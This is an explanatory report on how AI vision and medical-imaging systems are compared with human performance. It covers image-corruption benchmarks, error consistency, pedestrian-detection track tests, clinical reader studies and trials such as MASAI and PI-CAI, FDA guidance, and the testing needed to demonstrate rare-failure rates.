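A score of 1 means that the network is no worse than people at any level. Doing better than people at some levels can't make up for doing worse at others. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.64 for one type of blur, and 0.83 after the researchers retrained it with images from their own generator.

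No network matched human accuracy over the full range of visual change, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the best three networks were more accurate than people only at a visual change above 0.85, when the image was nearly destroyed. Those three did match people in consistency. Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C, the usual benchmark for corrupted images, uses five fixed settings per corruption and so covers only a third of the range of visual change for motion blur and 59% for brightness. Testing on ImageNet-C can therefore miss a network's weaknesses at other levels.

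Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *LAION-C*. They argue that models trained on huge collections of web images have seen plenty of blur, noise and compression, so a good score on those may reflect familiarity. Their six distortions are meant to be new to any model. They rebuild a photograph from tiles of other photographs (mosaic), shift strips of it sideways (glitched), redraw it in short vertical lines, cover it with shapes, cover it with small patches of other images (stickers), or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern.

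Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two more seconds to choose one of 16 categories, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. The researchers also tested 58 models.

| Accuracy | Best model overall | A ResNet-50 | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 28.0% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
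| Glitched | 70.8% | 20.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Checkerboard | 97.2% | 23.4% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Shapes | 81.0% | 21.2% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 7.0% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| All six | 67.5% | 19.9% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

The 55.2% for the "best person" averages the top scores of different people, because each student saw only two of the six distortions.

Exposure time and recruitment can't explain why the two studies disagree. The students in the laboratory had more than twelve times as long to look as Shen and colleagues' participants, and they worked in better conditions for a bonus. Both differences should have helped the students, yet they did worse relative to the best models than Shen and colleagues' participants did.

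The choice of distortion explains much more. On the mosaic, vertical-line and glitched images, the best people averaged 64.0% and the best overall model 57.7%. On the other three distortions, the best people averaged 46.5% and the model 77.2%. A benchmark with only the first three distortions would have put the best people ahead. The model's lead on covered objects may also have little to do with recognising the objects themselves. At the strongest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that models use what remains of the background. A detector that infers a boat from the surrounding water could easily miss one on a trailer.

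The results also depend on the generation of model tested. At least eight of the networks in Shen and colleagues' study were variants of ResNet-50, a design from 2015. The ResNet-50 in the table scored less than half as well as the average student, so Li and colleagues would also have found that people did better if they had tested only networks of that kind. But Shen and colleagues also tested some much stronger networks, and people still outperformed them.

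Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. Li and colleagues compare average scores, while Shen and colleagues require a network to do at least as well as people at every level of degradation. By that stricter standard, no model matched the best people on LAION-C either, because people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

Blur still lowers the accuracy of newer models. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) showed photographs at eight levels of blur to four people and 14 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Chen divided the accuracy each model lost to blur by the accuracy people lost. A model counted as similar to people only if the 90% interval for this ratio lay between 0.80 and 1.25. Seven of the 14 models met this criterion, and Gemini lost accuracy much as people did. The sample of four people is small,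 but the method is sound because it requires evidence of similarity instead of assuming it.

### Whether people and models fail on the same images

A person and a network can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different photographs. Error consistency, κ, measures how far two observers fail on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

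p_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

The observed agreement, p_obs, is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement, p_exp, is the share for independent observers with accuracies a₁ and a₂. A κ of 0 means the observers agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

Suppose a person and a network each get 60 of 100 degraded photographs right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 36 and both wrong on about 16, so they would agree on about 52. If they are actually both right on 48 and both wrong on 28, they agree on 76, and their error consistency (κ) is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two equally accurate observers as the value that would result if one copied that share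 of the other's results, here half, and otherwise performed independently.

The measure is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. If the network gets 90 photographs right and the person still gets 60, κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the person also fails on every image that the network gets wrong. A network can therefore look less human because it makes fewer mistakes. Klein and colleagues also show that the estimates are noisy. Even with 400 images, the 95% interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in an influential earlier study. When they recalculated that study's results with proper intervals, the gap remained, but many differences between models were not significant.

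On LAION-C, the error consistency (κ) between people and models was low. Li and colleagues give the range as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. Unequal accuracy doesn't fully account for this, because their overall accuracies would have allowed the best model and the average person to reach a κ of about 0.6. But only one person judged each image, so the experiment can't show how consistent people are with one another. If two people also had a κ of 0.4, the models at the top of the range would be about as consistent with people as people are with one another.

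In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) supply the missing comparison, using existing data in which four people judged each set of distorted images. They measured how much each distortion lowered human accuracy and sorted the conditions into four bands: close to normal, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people were guessing. They excluded the last band when comparing models because errors made by guessing have no meaningful pattern to compare.

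People agreed with one another more than with almost any of the 31 models, and no model came close to the human level of agreement overall. On moderately hard images, convolutional networks (the older design, which includes ResNet) made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design that divides images into patches. On very hard images the order reversed, and for some distortions the convolutional networks' error consistency fell almost to zero. Models trained on both images and text did well at both levels of difficulty. A developer who measured error consistency only in light fog might therefore pick the wrong network for dense fog.

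Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors make a system more predictable and trustworthy. Their argument is reasonable for a self-driving car, because pedestrians have some idea of when a driver can't see them and behave accordingly. It is less convincing for an emergency brake that backs up a driver, because a detector that missed the same pedestrians as the driver would be of little use.

### What synthetic corruption leaves out

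Images with artificial fog or noise are useful only if they predict performance in real bad weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models trained on clear street scenes against both synthetic corruptions and ACDC, a collection of photographs taken in real adverse conditions. Models that did well on one strongly tended to do well on the other. Synthetic images can therefore help a developer choose the better of two models, but they don't give the chosen model's miss rate in real fog, which could be several times its rate in artificial fog without changing the ranking. For a safety claim, the study therefore goes too far in concluding that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather.

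These experiments leave out some hazards. Corrupting a photograph adds no new objects to it, so rare sights such as an overturned lorry stay as rare as they were in the original collection. The visual-change measure works only for changes to pixel values, and Shen and colleagues note that geometric changes, such as a new viewing angle, would need a different measure. Hu and colleagues excluded every hazard that involves time, so the experiments don't test motion. They also apply one corruption at a time, while a winter evening can combine darkness, a frosted windscreen and a half-hidden pedestrian.

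The experiments so far measure average-case robustness, which is accuracy averaged over randomly chosen changes. Deliberate attacks require a test of worst-case robustness, which is accuracy when an opponent picks the most damaging change allowed for each image. If 1,000 speckle patterns could be added to any photograph, and exactly one of them fooled the network for each photograph, average-case accuracy would be 99.9% and worst-case accuracy would be zero. Dirt on the lens is unlikely to produce the damaging pattern, but someone with access to the network can search for it.

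Good worst-case results can't replace average-case ones. Adversarial tests usually allow only tiny changes to an image, chosen to confuse the network, and a network that withstands all of them may still fail in heavy frost. Ordinary weather endangers a pedestrian detector more often than attacks do, so most of the testing should cover the average case, with each level of degradation weighted by how often it occurs. Shen and colleagues weight all levels equally but suggest giving more weight to heavy snow for systems used in the Arctic.

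### Real cars on a dark track

Track tests include the movement and headlights that image experiments lack. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* analyses NHTSA-supervised tests of eleven vehicles from the 2020 model year. Each vehicle drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin with swinging arms. The mannequin crossed from the left or right, stood in the road facing away from the car, or walked ahead in the same direction as the car. Testers recorded whether the car gave a collision warning. The table combines the runs from all four situations.

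| Runs with a warning | Day | Night, low beam | Night, high beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 21 of 21 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 15 |
| Vehicle 4 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 12 |
| Vehicle 6 | 18 of 19 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 13 |
| Vehicle 8 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 11 | 5 of 17 |
| Vehicle 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All eleven vehicles | 174 of 190 (92%) | 102 of 152 (67%) | 159 of 191 (83%) |

Two vehicles that almost always warned by day never did so at night with low beams, while others were unaffected, so an average over all the cars would be a poor guide to any one of them. The warnings given at night also seem to have come later. For a mannequin crossing from the near side, the average time left before a collision when the warning came fell from 1.26 seconds by day to 0.86 seconds with low beams. At that speed, the distance left fell from about 14 m to under 10 m.

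Vehicle 4's results show why darkening photographs isn't enough. In daylight, the car gave a warning on all six runs in which the mannequin stood or walked ahead of it, and on none of the six in which the mannequin crossed its path. The light and the mannequin were the same, so the difference must come from the mannequin's movement or the angle of its body. The tests recorded only warnings, so the car may have detected the crossing mannequin but not treated it as being in danger. The owners' manuals for the tested cars list further weaknesses that no noise or blur filter would reveal, including trouble detecting people with umbrellas or luggage, people in wheelchairs and small children.

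Public image collections wouldn't have revealed the low-beam problem either. Hsu reviewed eight sets of pedestrian images published between 2010 and 2020. Three included night scenes, but none recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam, and none was reported to contain snow, fog or smoke.

Hsu's statistical analysis has the same weakness as Hu and colleagues' limits. Hsu used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, to check whether each car responded differently to crossing and non-crossing pedestrians, and treated a non-significant result as consistent behaviour. With low beams, vehicles 6 and 8 have a p-value of 1, the most consistent result possible, because they never gave a warning.

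The tests had no human drivers, so they can't show whether the cars did better or worse than people. They also had few runs. A car that warns on all ten runs could still have a true miss rate of up to 31%, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, and all ten runs used the same mannequin on the same track. Developers could get more data from each run by recording the car's camera footage, adding frost or noise to the frames in steps, and showing them to both the detector and people. This would produce thousands of paired judgements of a mannequin that physically moved through the headlights.

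## Reader studies and clinical trials in medicine

Hospital archives contain records of human performance, which the track tests lacked. A stored scan usually comes with a radiologist's report, and often with a biopsy result or later diagnosis that shows whether the radiologist was right. Medical researchers have used these archives to compare software with people on real cases, and a few have also tested what happens to patients when clinicians use the software.

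### Running software on old scans

The cheapest design is to run the software on old scans and compare its answers with the decisions doctors made. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), a study led by Google researchers, did this with mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women. The study counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of a British scan or 27 months of an American one. The software's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the American radiologists' rate, and its false negative rate was 9.4 points lower. The differences from the first of the two British readers were smaller, at 1.2 and 2.7 points. The software was non-inferior to the second British reader and to the readers' joint decision, but not clearly better.

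This design has a realistic human baseline, because the radiologists were doing their ordinary work on an ordinary mix of patients. But their decisions influenced the ground truth. A woman whom the radiologist recalled could have a biopsy within weeks, while one whom only the software would have recalled went home, and the software's decision counted as correct only if she was diagnosed with cancer before follow-up ended. Long follow-up reduces this bias in favour of the radiologists but can't remove it.

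The bias is worse when researchers have no follow-up. A British evaluation of prostate MRI software, in *Proceedings of the 22nd International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting* (2023), assumed that men with a clear scan and no biopsy had no cancer. The radiologists' sensitivity was 99%, which the abstract attributes to this assumption. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a fuller paper on the software, made the same assumption and reported an AUC of 0.91 for the software and 0.95 for the radiologists. It judged the software non-inferior, using a 10% margin. The true gap may be smaller, since the radiologists' score is almost certainly too high.

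### A reader study with 62 radiologists

In a reader study, several clinicians judge the same scans under controlled conditions, so the result doesn't depend on which doctor was on duty. PI-CAI, an international project on prostate MRI, ran one of the largest. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62 radiologists from 20 countries made 6,174 readings of 400 examinations, with a median of 18 radiologists per examination.

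Of the 400 men, 133 had clinically significant cancer, meaning cancer of at least intermediate risk. Researchers call a case mix enriched when it contains more disease than the clinic would see. Enrichment saves work, since a study would need about 3,300 scans to include 133 cases in a screening population where 4% of men have significant cancer. Negative cases also needed confirmation, which in the PI-CAI training data came from histology or three years of follow-up, according to *Semi-supervised learning in prostate MRI tumor detection approaches fully supervised performance*.

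PI-CAI's researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 0.05 in advance, and the software outperformed the radiologists. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports an AUC of 0.91 for the software and 0.86 for the radiologists. When its threshold was set to match the radiologists' specificity of 57.7%, the software detected 6.8% more significant cancers than they did.

The same project also compared the software with the reports that radiologists had written in routine practice for 1,000 men, and here the software had no lead. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, the PI-CAI paper in *The Lancet Oncology* (2024) gives a specificity of 68.9% for the software and 69.0% for routine practice. The radiologists in the reader study had lower sensitivity (89.4%) and specificity (57.7%). Some of the difference between the reader study and routine practice must come from the bias described above,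 because a radiologist's suspicion led to the biopsy. But clinicians in routine practice also had the patient's history and could consult colleagues. Reader studies remove most of these advantages, so software that beats radiologists in one may only equal them in a hospital.

### The prostate comparison of October 2026

PI-CAI's test scans came from the Netherlands and Norway. In October 2026 the researchers published SCARLET-1, which tested a newer version of the software on men from three trials run elsewhere. PRIME recruited men with suspected cancer in 11 countries, while STHLM3-MRI in Stockholm and IP1-PROSTAGRAM in London were screening trials. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) gives AUCs of 0.86, 0.89 and 0.84 for the three groups.

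Many of these men, 67% in the Stockholm trial, never had a biopsy because their scans looked clear. Saha and colleagues therefore chose the software's rate of agreement with the "standard of care diagnosis" as their main result instead of accuracy. This diagnosis was the biopsy result if there was one and otherwise the negative verdict of at least two expert radiologists. The software would count as interchangeable with radiologists if the lower end of the 95% interval for its agreement rate was no more than five percentage points below the average radiologist's rate. They estimated the radiologist's rate from the PI-CAI reader study, adjusting for how common cancer was in each group.

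The software passed easily in all three groups, but a program that never reported cancer would too. The last column of the table shows how often such a program's output would match the diagnosis.

| Group | Men with significant cancer | Pass mark | Software | "No cancer" for every man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 30% | 62.5% | 83.0% | 70% |
| STHLM3-MRI | 17% | 69.6% | 87.9% | 83% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 4% | 68.0% | 87.7% | 96% |

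The prevalences and pass marks come from the protocol, and the software's results come from Yesil (2026), *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*. With 476 men in PRIME, the lower bound of the useless program's interval would be about 66%, still above the pass mark.

The pass marks are low because radiologists accept many false alarms to avoid missing cancers, and each false alarm counts as a disagreement. Saha and colleagues calculated that even nearly perfect software would reach only 69.9% agreement if it raised as many false alarms as radiologists do. They therefore set the software's threshold to give the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, but kept the radiologists' cautious threshold. Hall reports that the software's agreement in PRIME was 15.6 points higher than the radiologists', but much of that lead could come from the difference in thresholds. The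 AUCs are better evidence, since a program that gave every man the same answer would score 0.5.

Comparing the software with radiologists at a stricter threshold, on men with biopsy results, gave opposite outcomes in the two screening trials. Hall reports that in Stockholm the software found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In London it found a similar number of cancers with over 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. A hospital couldn't have predicted from the AUCs, 0.89 and 0.84, which result it would get.

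Results also varied between hospitals. Yesil reports that 28% of the 25 sites had an AUC below 0.80 and 32% had one of 0.90 or more. Much of this spread, which Yesil treats as a hidden risk, could be chance. PRIME had 476 men in 18 cities, or about 26 men and eight cancers per city. If the 25 sites were that small and the software had a true AUC of 0.86 at each, we'd expect about a quarter of them to score below 0.80 and a third above 0.90. Larger sites would vary less by chance. The AUC also fell from 0.88 on the best scans to 0.78 on degraded ones, which is more convincing evidence of a real difference.

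These studies all used old scans. PARADIGM, a prospective trial led by University College London, began in 2026 to test whether AI can match expert radiologists at reading prostate MRI, according to MedImaging International's *International Study Assesses AI for Prostate Cancer MRI Interpretation*.

### A trial against fixed thresholds

A prospective trial settles its rules first and then recruits patients, so nobody can choose the cases or the threshold after seeing the answers. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran one for IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. They reported it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. (A pivotal trial is the main one a developer submits to a regulator.)

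The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. Staff there, who had no background in eye imaging, photographed each patient's retinas, and the software decided whether to refer the patient. Specialist photographers then took wider images and a depth scan, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to provide the ground truth.

| | Threshold fixed in advance | Result (95% interval) |
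|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) |
| Patients with gradable images | None used here | 96.1% (94.6–97.3) |

The sensitivity and specificity include a correction because the researchers recruited extra high-risk patients. In the uncorrected data, the software missed 25 of 198 patients with the disease and wrongly referred 65 of 621 without it. The interval for specificity is entirely above its threshold, but the one for sensitivity extends about three points below its 85% threshold, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat lower than 85%.

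Another 33 patients had ground truth but no result, because the software rejected their photographs. The 87.2% sensitivity excludes them. If all 33 had the disease and the clinic took no further action, sensitivity would fall to about 75%. In practice a clinic should refer anyone whose images fail, which protects the patient but adds to the specialists' work. Accuracy reported only on gradable images therefore leaves out either missed disease or extra referrals, depending on what the clinic does when images fail.

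The IDx-DR trial had no human comparison group. IDx-DR makes the referral decision without a clinician reading the images. The usual alternative is to send the patient to an eye specialist, and many patients never go. Primary care doctors would have been a weak comparison because they don't usually do this job. Eye specialists would also have been a weak comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had sensitivities of 33% to 73% against the same kind of ground truth, so software with a sensitivity of 75% could outperform them and still miss a quarter of the patients who need treatment.

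A fixed threshold avoids the need to find the right people to compare with, but someone has to justify the number. With an 85% sensitivity target, a system can miss about one in seven patients who have the disease. That may be reasonable for a slow disease and a test that patients repeat every year, but it would be hard to justify for a pedestrian detector.

### Watching both at work

Northwell Health, an American hospital group, compared radiologists with software that searches CT scans for aneurysms, weak spots in arteries that can burst. During routine care, its radiologists read 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels in the head without seeing the software's output for the same scans. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) gives percentages and the number of aneurysms that only the software found, and the other counts can be calculated from these.

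| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found | 140 | 165 |
| Aneurysms missed | 55 | 30 |
| False alarms | 11 | 46 |
| Sensitivity | 71.8% | 84.6% |
| Positive calls that were right | 92.7% | 78.2% |

The software made 76 errors in total and the radiologists made 66. Most people would still prefer the software's errors, because a missed aneurysm can kill and a false alarm usually just leads to a second look.

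The counts also show a gap in the ground truth, because the radiologists, the software or both had found each of the 195 aneurysms. The researchers probably verified only scans that the radiologists or the software had flagged, so an aneurysm that both missed would count as a correct negative. Both true sensitivities are therefore likely to be lower than the measured values. The comparison between them is sounder, because the same missing cases would lower both.

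The radiologists never saw the software's output, so the study doesn't show how they would have used it. They might have accepted its 46 false alarms, or dismissed some of the 55 aneurysms they had missed the first time.

### A randomised trial of 106,000 women

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, tested radiologists' use of software (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). After a woman had her mammogram, the hospital's image system randomly assigned it to one of two ways of reading. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden, and the second could see the first one's opinion.

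In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they read the image once unaided and again with marks on the suspicious areas. They were told to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the alarm was obviously false. Each of the sixteen radiologists rolled a die before a session to decide which group's mammograms to read.

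The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Screening failed to catch these cancers in time, and they tend to have a worse prognosis. Because the researchers waited for them to appear, the ground truth didn't depend only on what the radiologists or software had flagged.

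Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the counts of detected cancers, recalls and readings that Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025.

| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
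| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times that of the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within it. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they support the claim that the new procedure isn't much worse on this measure but don't show that it is better.

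The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the only missed cancers it counts are interval cancers. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced before the next screening. The next round would have caught some of them, and finding those early may help the women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the software led to needless treatment. The interval cancers in the software group were less often invasive (75 against 89), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues describe this difference without testing it. Lång told The ASCO Post, in *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*,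 that studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness would help to show the long-term benefits and risks.

The MASAI trial didn't measure Transpara's own accuracy. A radiologist read every mammogram, and no woman was recalled for tests because of the software alone. The extra cancers detected could be due to the software's marks, its risk scores, the instruction to recall the riskiest 1%, or radiologists paying more attention when they knew a mammogram was high-risk. The trial compared two whole procedures, so it can't separate these causes. That hardly matters to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the procedure, but it means MASAI can't show that software reads mammograms better than people.

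*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study in which software replaced one of two radiologists. One radiologist with the software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the software alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). In AI-STREAM, a prospective Korean study of screening with a single reader, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with the software's help. The review calculates a combined result for these two trials and MASAI but advises against using it because the trials tested different things.

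Random assignment makes the groups in MASAI, the Swedish trial, comparable. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German study of more than 460,000 women in which radiologists chose whether to use the software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but radiologists may have based their choice on factors that no database records. The German and Swedish results are in the same direction, which makes both more believable.

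MASAI was limited to one reading unit in Malmö, mammography machines from one manufacturer, and mostly experienced radiologists. The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared Transpara 1.7, the version used in the trial, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to about the same share of interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). Hospitals using the new version would probably do at least as well, but no randomised trial has tested this.

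### Why good scores fail to transfer

Software can score well by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

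A network could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more suspicious than every NIH image would give an AUC of 0.861 without using any evidence from the lungs. A test on patients from the training hospitals can't detect this shortcut, because it works on those patients.

Comparing hospitals usually means comparing different patients as well. Yilmaz, Harmon and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a previously developed deep learning-based prostate lesion detection algorithm*, avoided this problem by studying men who had been scanned twice, once elsewhere and once at the researchers' own centre. The software performed only modestly on the outside scans, and it found more lesions when one type of image in the scan was of better quality. A drop in performance at new hospitals can also reverse the result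 of a comparison with people. Hall (2026), in *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI*, reports that one model's AUC was over 14% lower than the radiologists' in external testing.

Good average performance can also hide poor performance on a particular group of patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, examined a network that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 among patients who already had a chest drain (the tube used to treat a collapsed lung), and 0.77 among those without one. The network had probably learned to recognise the drain. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, since doctors have already found the collapsed lung in the others.

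An ordinary subgroup table wouldn't have shown this because nobody had labelled the drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found it by having a radiologist look through the images. Labelled groups are easier to check. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, 2026) reports that prostate MRI software had an overall AUC of 0.813 in 600 patients, but a significantly lower AUC in men under active surveillance, whose doctors are monitoring a known cancer.

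The probability that a positive result is correct depends on prevalence, even if the software has the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere. Suppose software with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 89%, roughly the stricter setting in the prostate study, is used on 1,000 men from each of the three groups.

| Men with significant cancer | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Chance that a positive result is right |
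|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 225 | 75 | 77 | 75% |
| 170 (17%) | 128 | 42 | 91 | 58% |
| 40 (4%) | 30 | 10 | 106 | 22% |

In the group where 4% have cancer, nearly four of every five alarms are false. A biopsy policy that is sensible at the first prevalence could do more harm than good at the last. An enriched reader study does not show this unless someone recalculates its results for the intended population. The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, which is optimistic. Screening finds cancers earlier, when they are smaller and harder to see. *AI Prostate MRI Misses Specificity* describes prostate software with a clear specificity gap in a screening trial.

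Systems can also disappoint in practice because researchers often remove bad images before testing. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, a reader study from the PI-CAI group, excluded scans with severe artefacts, which is reasonable if the hospital would repeat such scans anyway. Beede and colleagues (2020) watched nurses in Thai clinics use Google's retinopathy software, which had performed well on research images. The software rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs, partly because nurses were taking them in poorly lit rooms. Some patients then had to travel to another clinic for an examination they didn't need.

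Clinicians may also change how they work when software gives them an answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. A radiologist who relies on the software this heavily is no longer an independent check on it, so combining their separately measured accuracies would overstate how well the two work together.

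Retrospective estimates of saved work are only a starting point. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study which estimated that software triage could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The estimate uses decisions that radiologists made before any triage existed. Radiologists who knew that every mammogram they read was high-risk might find more cancers, recall more healthy women, or both.

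### What the American regulator asks for

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, distinguishes the performance of the software from that of the clinician using it. Its guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, revised in 2022, recommends evidence on both. The guidance isn't legally binding, but a developer who takes a different approach has to justify it.

Standalone testing measures the software's performance without a reader. The FDA asks for test cases that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients and equipment. Developers should report sensitivity and false alarms with confidence intervals, and break the results down by factors such as the size and type of the abnormality, the scanner and the hospital. Developers who reuse a test set for a later version need controls to keep them from tuning the software to it. These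 practices address several of the problems above, though a breakdown only helps with factors that someone recorded.

Reader testing measures how well clinicians perform with and without the software. FDA's companion guidance on clinical performance recommends that several readers from the intended users judge the same cases both ways, and that the analysis account for variation among readers and among cases. It accepts enriched case mixes. If the two readings take place in separate sessions, it recommends at least four weeks between them so that readers forget the images.

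Some studies save time by having readers judge each scan twice in a row, first unaided and then with the software's output, as six readers did in *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*. The FDA accepts this order for software meant to be used as a second look. However, readers have already seen the scan once when they judge it with the software, so some of any improvement may come from looking twice.

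A draft guidance from January 2025 extends similar expectations to all AI-based medical devices, including results for relevant subgroups and plans for monitoring performance after sale. The FDA also lets developers submit a plan that describes future changes to the software and the tests each change must pass. A company can then release a version covered by the plan without a new application.

None of this requires a developer of detection software to show in a randomised trial that patients do better. A reader study on an enriched set of a few hundred cases can be enough to bring such a product to market. Results like those from the MASAI trial, which took two years to collect, usually come later, and only if someone funds a trial.

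## How much testing rare failures require

The trial of IDx-DR, the retinopathy software, measured a miss rate of about one in eight with only 819 patients. Dangerous failures of a pedestrian detector have to be far rarer than that, and demonstrating a lower failure rate takes more test cases.

The easiest result to analyse is a clean test, one without a single failure. Suppose a component fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. It gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is under 5%, a clean test would be surprising, so the tester can rule out p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives

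p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the detector in the running example had made no errors on its 2,000 images, the test would show only that its error rate is below about 0.15%. At ten frames a second, that still allows a mistake every 67 seconds. Showing that a component fails no more than once in ten million trials takes 30 million trials without a failure. If the component fails once, the tester needs 47 million trials to support the same claim, and if it fails twice, 63 million.

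These numbers are the minimum, because a good component can easily fail the test. A component whose true failure rate is half the target has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million trials without a failure. Even one whose rate is a tenth of the target has a 26% chance of failing at least once. The trials also have to be independent, which frames from the same drive are not.

### Testing aircraft software for a million years

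Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before carmakers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

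Such a strict requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many safety-critical systems.

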